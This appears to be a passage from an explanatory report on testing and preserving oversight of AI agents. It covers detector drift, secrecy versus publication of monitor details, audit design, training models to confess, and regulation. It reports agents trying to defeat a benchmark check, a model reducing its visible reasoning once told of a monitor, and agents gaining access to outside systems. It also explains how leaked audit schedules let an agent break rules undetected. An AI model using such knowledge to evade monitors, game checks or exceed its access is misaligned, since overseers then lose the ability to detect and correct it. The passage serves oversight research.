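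OpenAI therefore tests its internal monitoring in several ways: on recorded incidents, on simulated attacks, through audits of current traffic, and with red teams. Each has a different weakness. Recorded incidents exaggerate the detection rate if the monitor being tested is the one that found them. Models may recognize simulated attacks as tests. Audits avoid both problems but reveal little about rare misbehavior. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.1% are bad, and that limit is ten times the total rate of misbehavior in this example.

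When a developer replaces the model and the detector at the same time, a single new detection rate can hide a large change. Running both the old and new detectors on transcripts from both models separates the effect of the new model from that of the new detector, as these invented detection rates show.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 90% | 70% |
| New detector | 92% | 88% |

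The old detector scored 90% last year but only 70% on the new model, and its replacement brought the score back up to 88%. Comparing only the 90% with the 88% would hide the old detector's 20-point loss. If the next replacement recovers less than this one did, the developer has an early warning that the evidence detectors rely on is disappearing.

Retraining a detector can restore its power after drift, as with malware detectors, but each round needs new labels, and retraining may become harder. Taylor recommends studying whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internal concepts so much that effective probes become harder to train. The AISI report also recommends that developers forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that an argument for a model's safety doesn't become invalid without anyone noticing.

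### Secrecy and publication

Keeping information about detectors away from models should reduce adaptation that depends on that information. Developers can filter documents about monitoring out of the training data or avoid publishing details of their detectors. Haskins and colleagues showed that such documents can sharply lower a monitor's detection rate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a broader reason to filter. A model trained on many examples of people, organizations or AI systems evading oversight may do the same, even when its instructions clearly forbid it.

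Published information can change how agents behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read a public description of the benchmark and expected a check on whether they had used the intended method. They looked for ways to defeat that check, although OpenAI's grader didn't include one.

In Gans and Holden's model, audits can work even if the agent knows that they happen and how often, but the agent must not learn in advance which pieces of work will be checked. Suppose breaking a rule gives the agent a payoff of 1, and finding out whether an audit is coming reduces its payoff by 0.2. An agent that finds out can break the rule only when no audit is coming. If auditors check a share *p* of the work, this strategy earns (1 − *p*) − 0.2 on average, which is positive unless *p* is at least 80%. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent never risks it. Rare audits with severe penalties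 are therefore the most vulnerable to leaks.

The case for publication is that outsiders find weaknesses the developer missed. The history of adversarial machine learning supports this, since secrecy would have protected designers' mistaken claims from scrutiny as much as it protected their defenses from attack. Customers and governments also need published results to tell a good monitor from a bad one.

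Confidential access for outside reviewers is a compromise. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks with access to the company's code, monitor prompts and staff. They found several new vulnerabilities and reported the details only to OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside developers and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect a model operating without authorization, and are trustworthy themselves. Coverage can matter as much as accuracy. If misbehavior is spread evenly across a model's work, a monitor that sees 80% of the work and catches 90% of the misbehavior there catches 72% overall. The public still has to trust the reviewers, who depend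 on the developer for access.

A developer could reasonably publish the kinds of monitor it uses, their detection and false-alarm rates, and how it measured those rates, while withholding exact prompts, thresholds, audit schedules and known blind spots. This should work well for probes, which seem to lose little when a model learns only that they exist. It works less well for CoT monitors, because Astra wrote less reasoning when given just one sentence about the monitor.

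Filtering could help there, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments added documents about monitoring and measured the harm, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by removing such documents from a model's vast training data. Thorough filtering would also remove knowledge that a model needs to help with safety research or serve as a monitor.

### Training models to be easier to oversee

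Training for oversight is meant to produce more evidence of misbehavior, whereas the other practices are meant to preserve evidence that models happen to leave. It teaches models to be honest, to reason transparently or to confess to misbehavior. According to the AISI report, most such methods are at an early stage, but many of the experts interviewed thought that, with enough effort, these methods could become a central part of oversight as models need written reasoning less.

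The experts disagree about whether training a model to confess misbehavior would carry over to real use. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to confess only when it expects a grader to check. Both would look the same during training. Evaluation awareness makes the second more plausible, and a model could behave this way without any long-term plan.

Rewarding honest reasoning also conflicts with keeping detectors' verdicts out of the reward, because the developer has to judge the reasoning to reward it. If the judge mistakes plausible text for honest text, it rewards obfuscation. This training is safest on tasks where the developer knows the truth independently, for example because someone planted the opportunity to cheat.

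The most useful measure of training a model to confess is how often it confesses to misbehavior that the monitors missed. Suppose monitors catch 80% of misbehavior and the model confesses to half of it. Confessions would raise the total detected to 90% if they were unrelated to what the monitors catch, but would add nothing if the model confessed only to misbehavior the monitors also catch.

The urgency of this work depends on two other disputes that UK AISI records. The experts disagree about whether models that reason entirely in their activations will replace today's models, which would remove one of the strongest sources of evidence. They also disagree about whether monitoring actions, along with measures such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. Someone who expects text-based reasoning to last and trusts action monitoring will see less need for models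 that report on themselves.

Developers may also have too little incentive to keep their models monitorable, since a design that makes a model harder to monitor can also make it more capable. This is one reason to consider a legal requirement. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems that no one can monitor undermine accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce the ability to scrutinize a system. It cites a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside systems. Investigators of such an incident need to establish what the agent did and why, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

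Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of its use. These duties have not yet taken effect. The standard is flexible, but it doesn't specify what share of misbehavior an overseer should be able to detect. A law that required readable chains of thought would be easier to enforce, but developers could comply with text that no longer reflects what the model does. If a regulator set a minimum score on a published monitorability test, developers could train their models to pass it, so the regulator would also need its own held-out tests and would have to use them sparingly.
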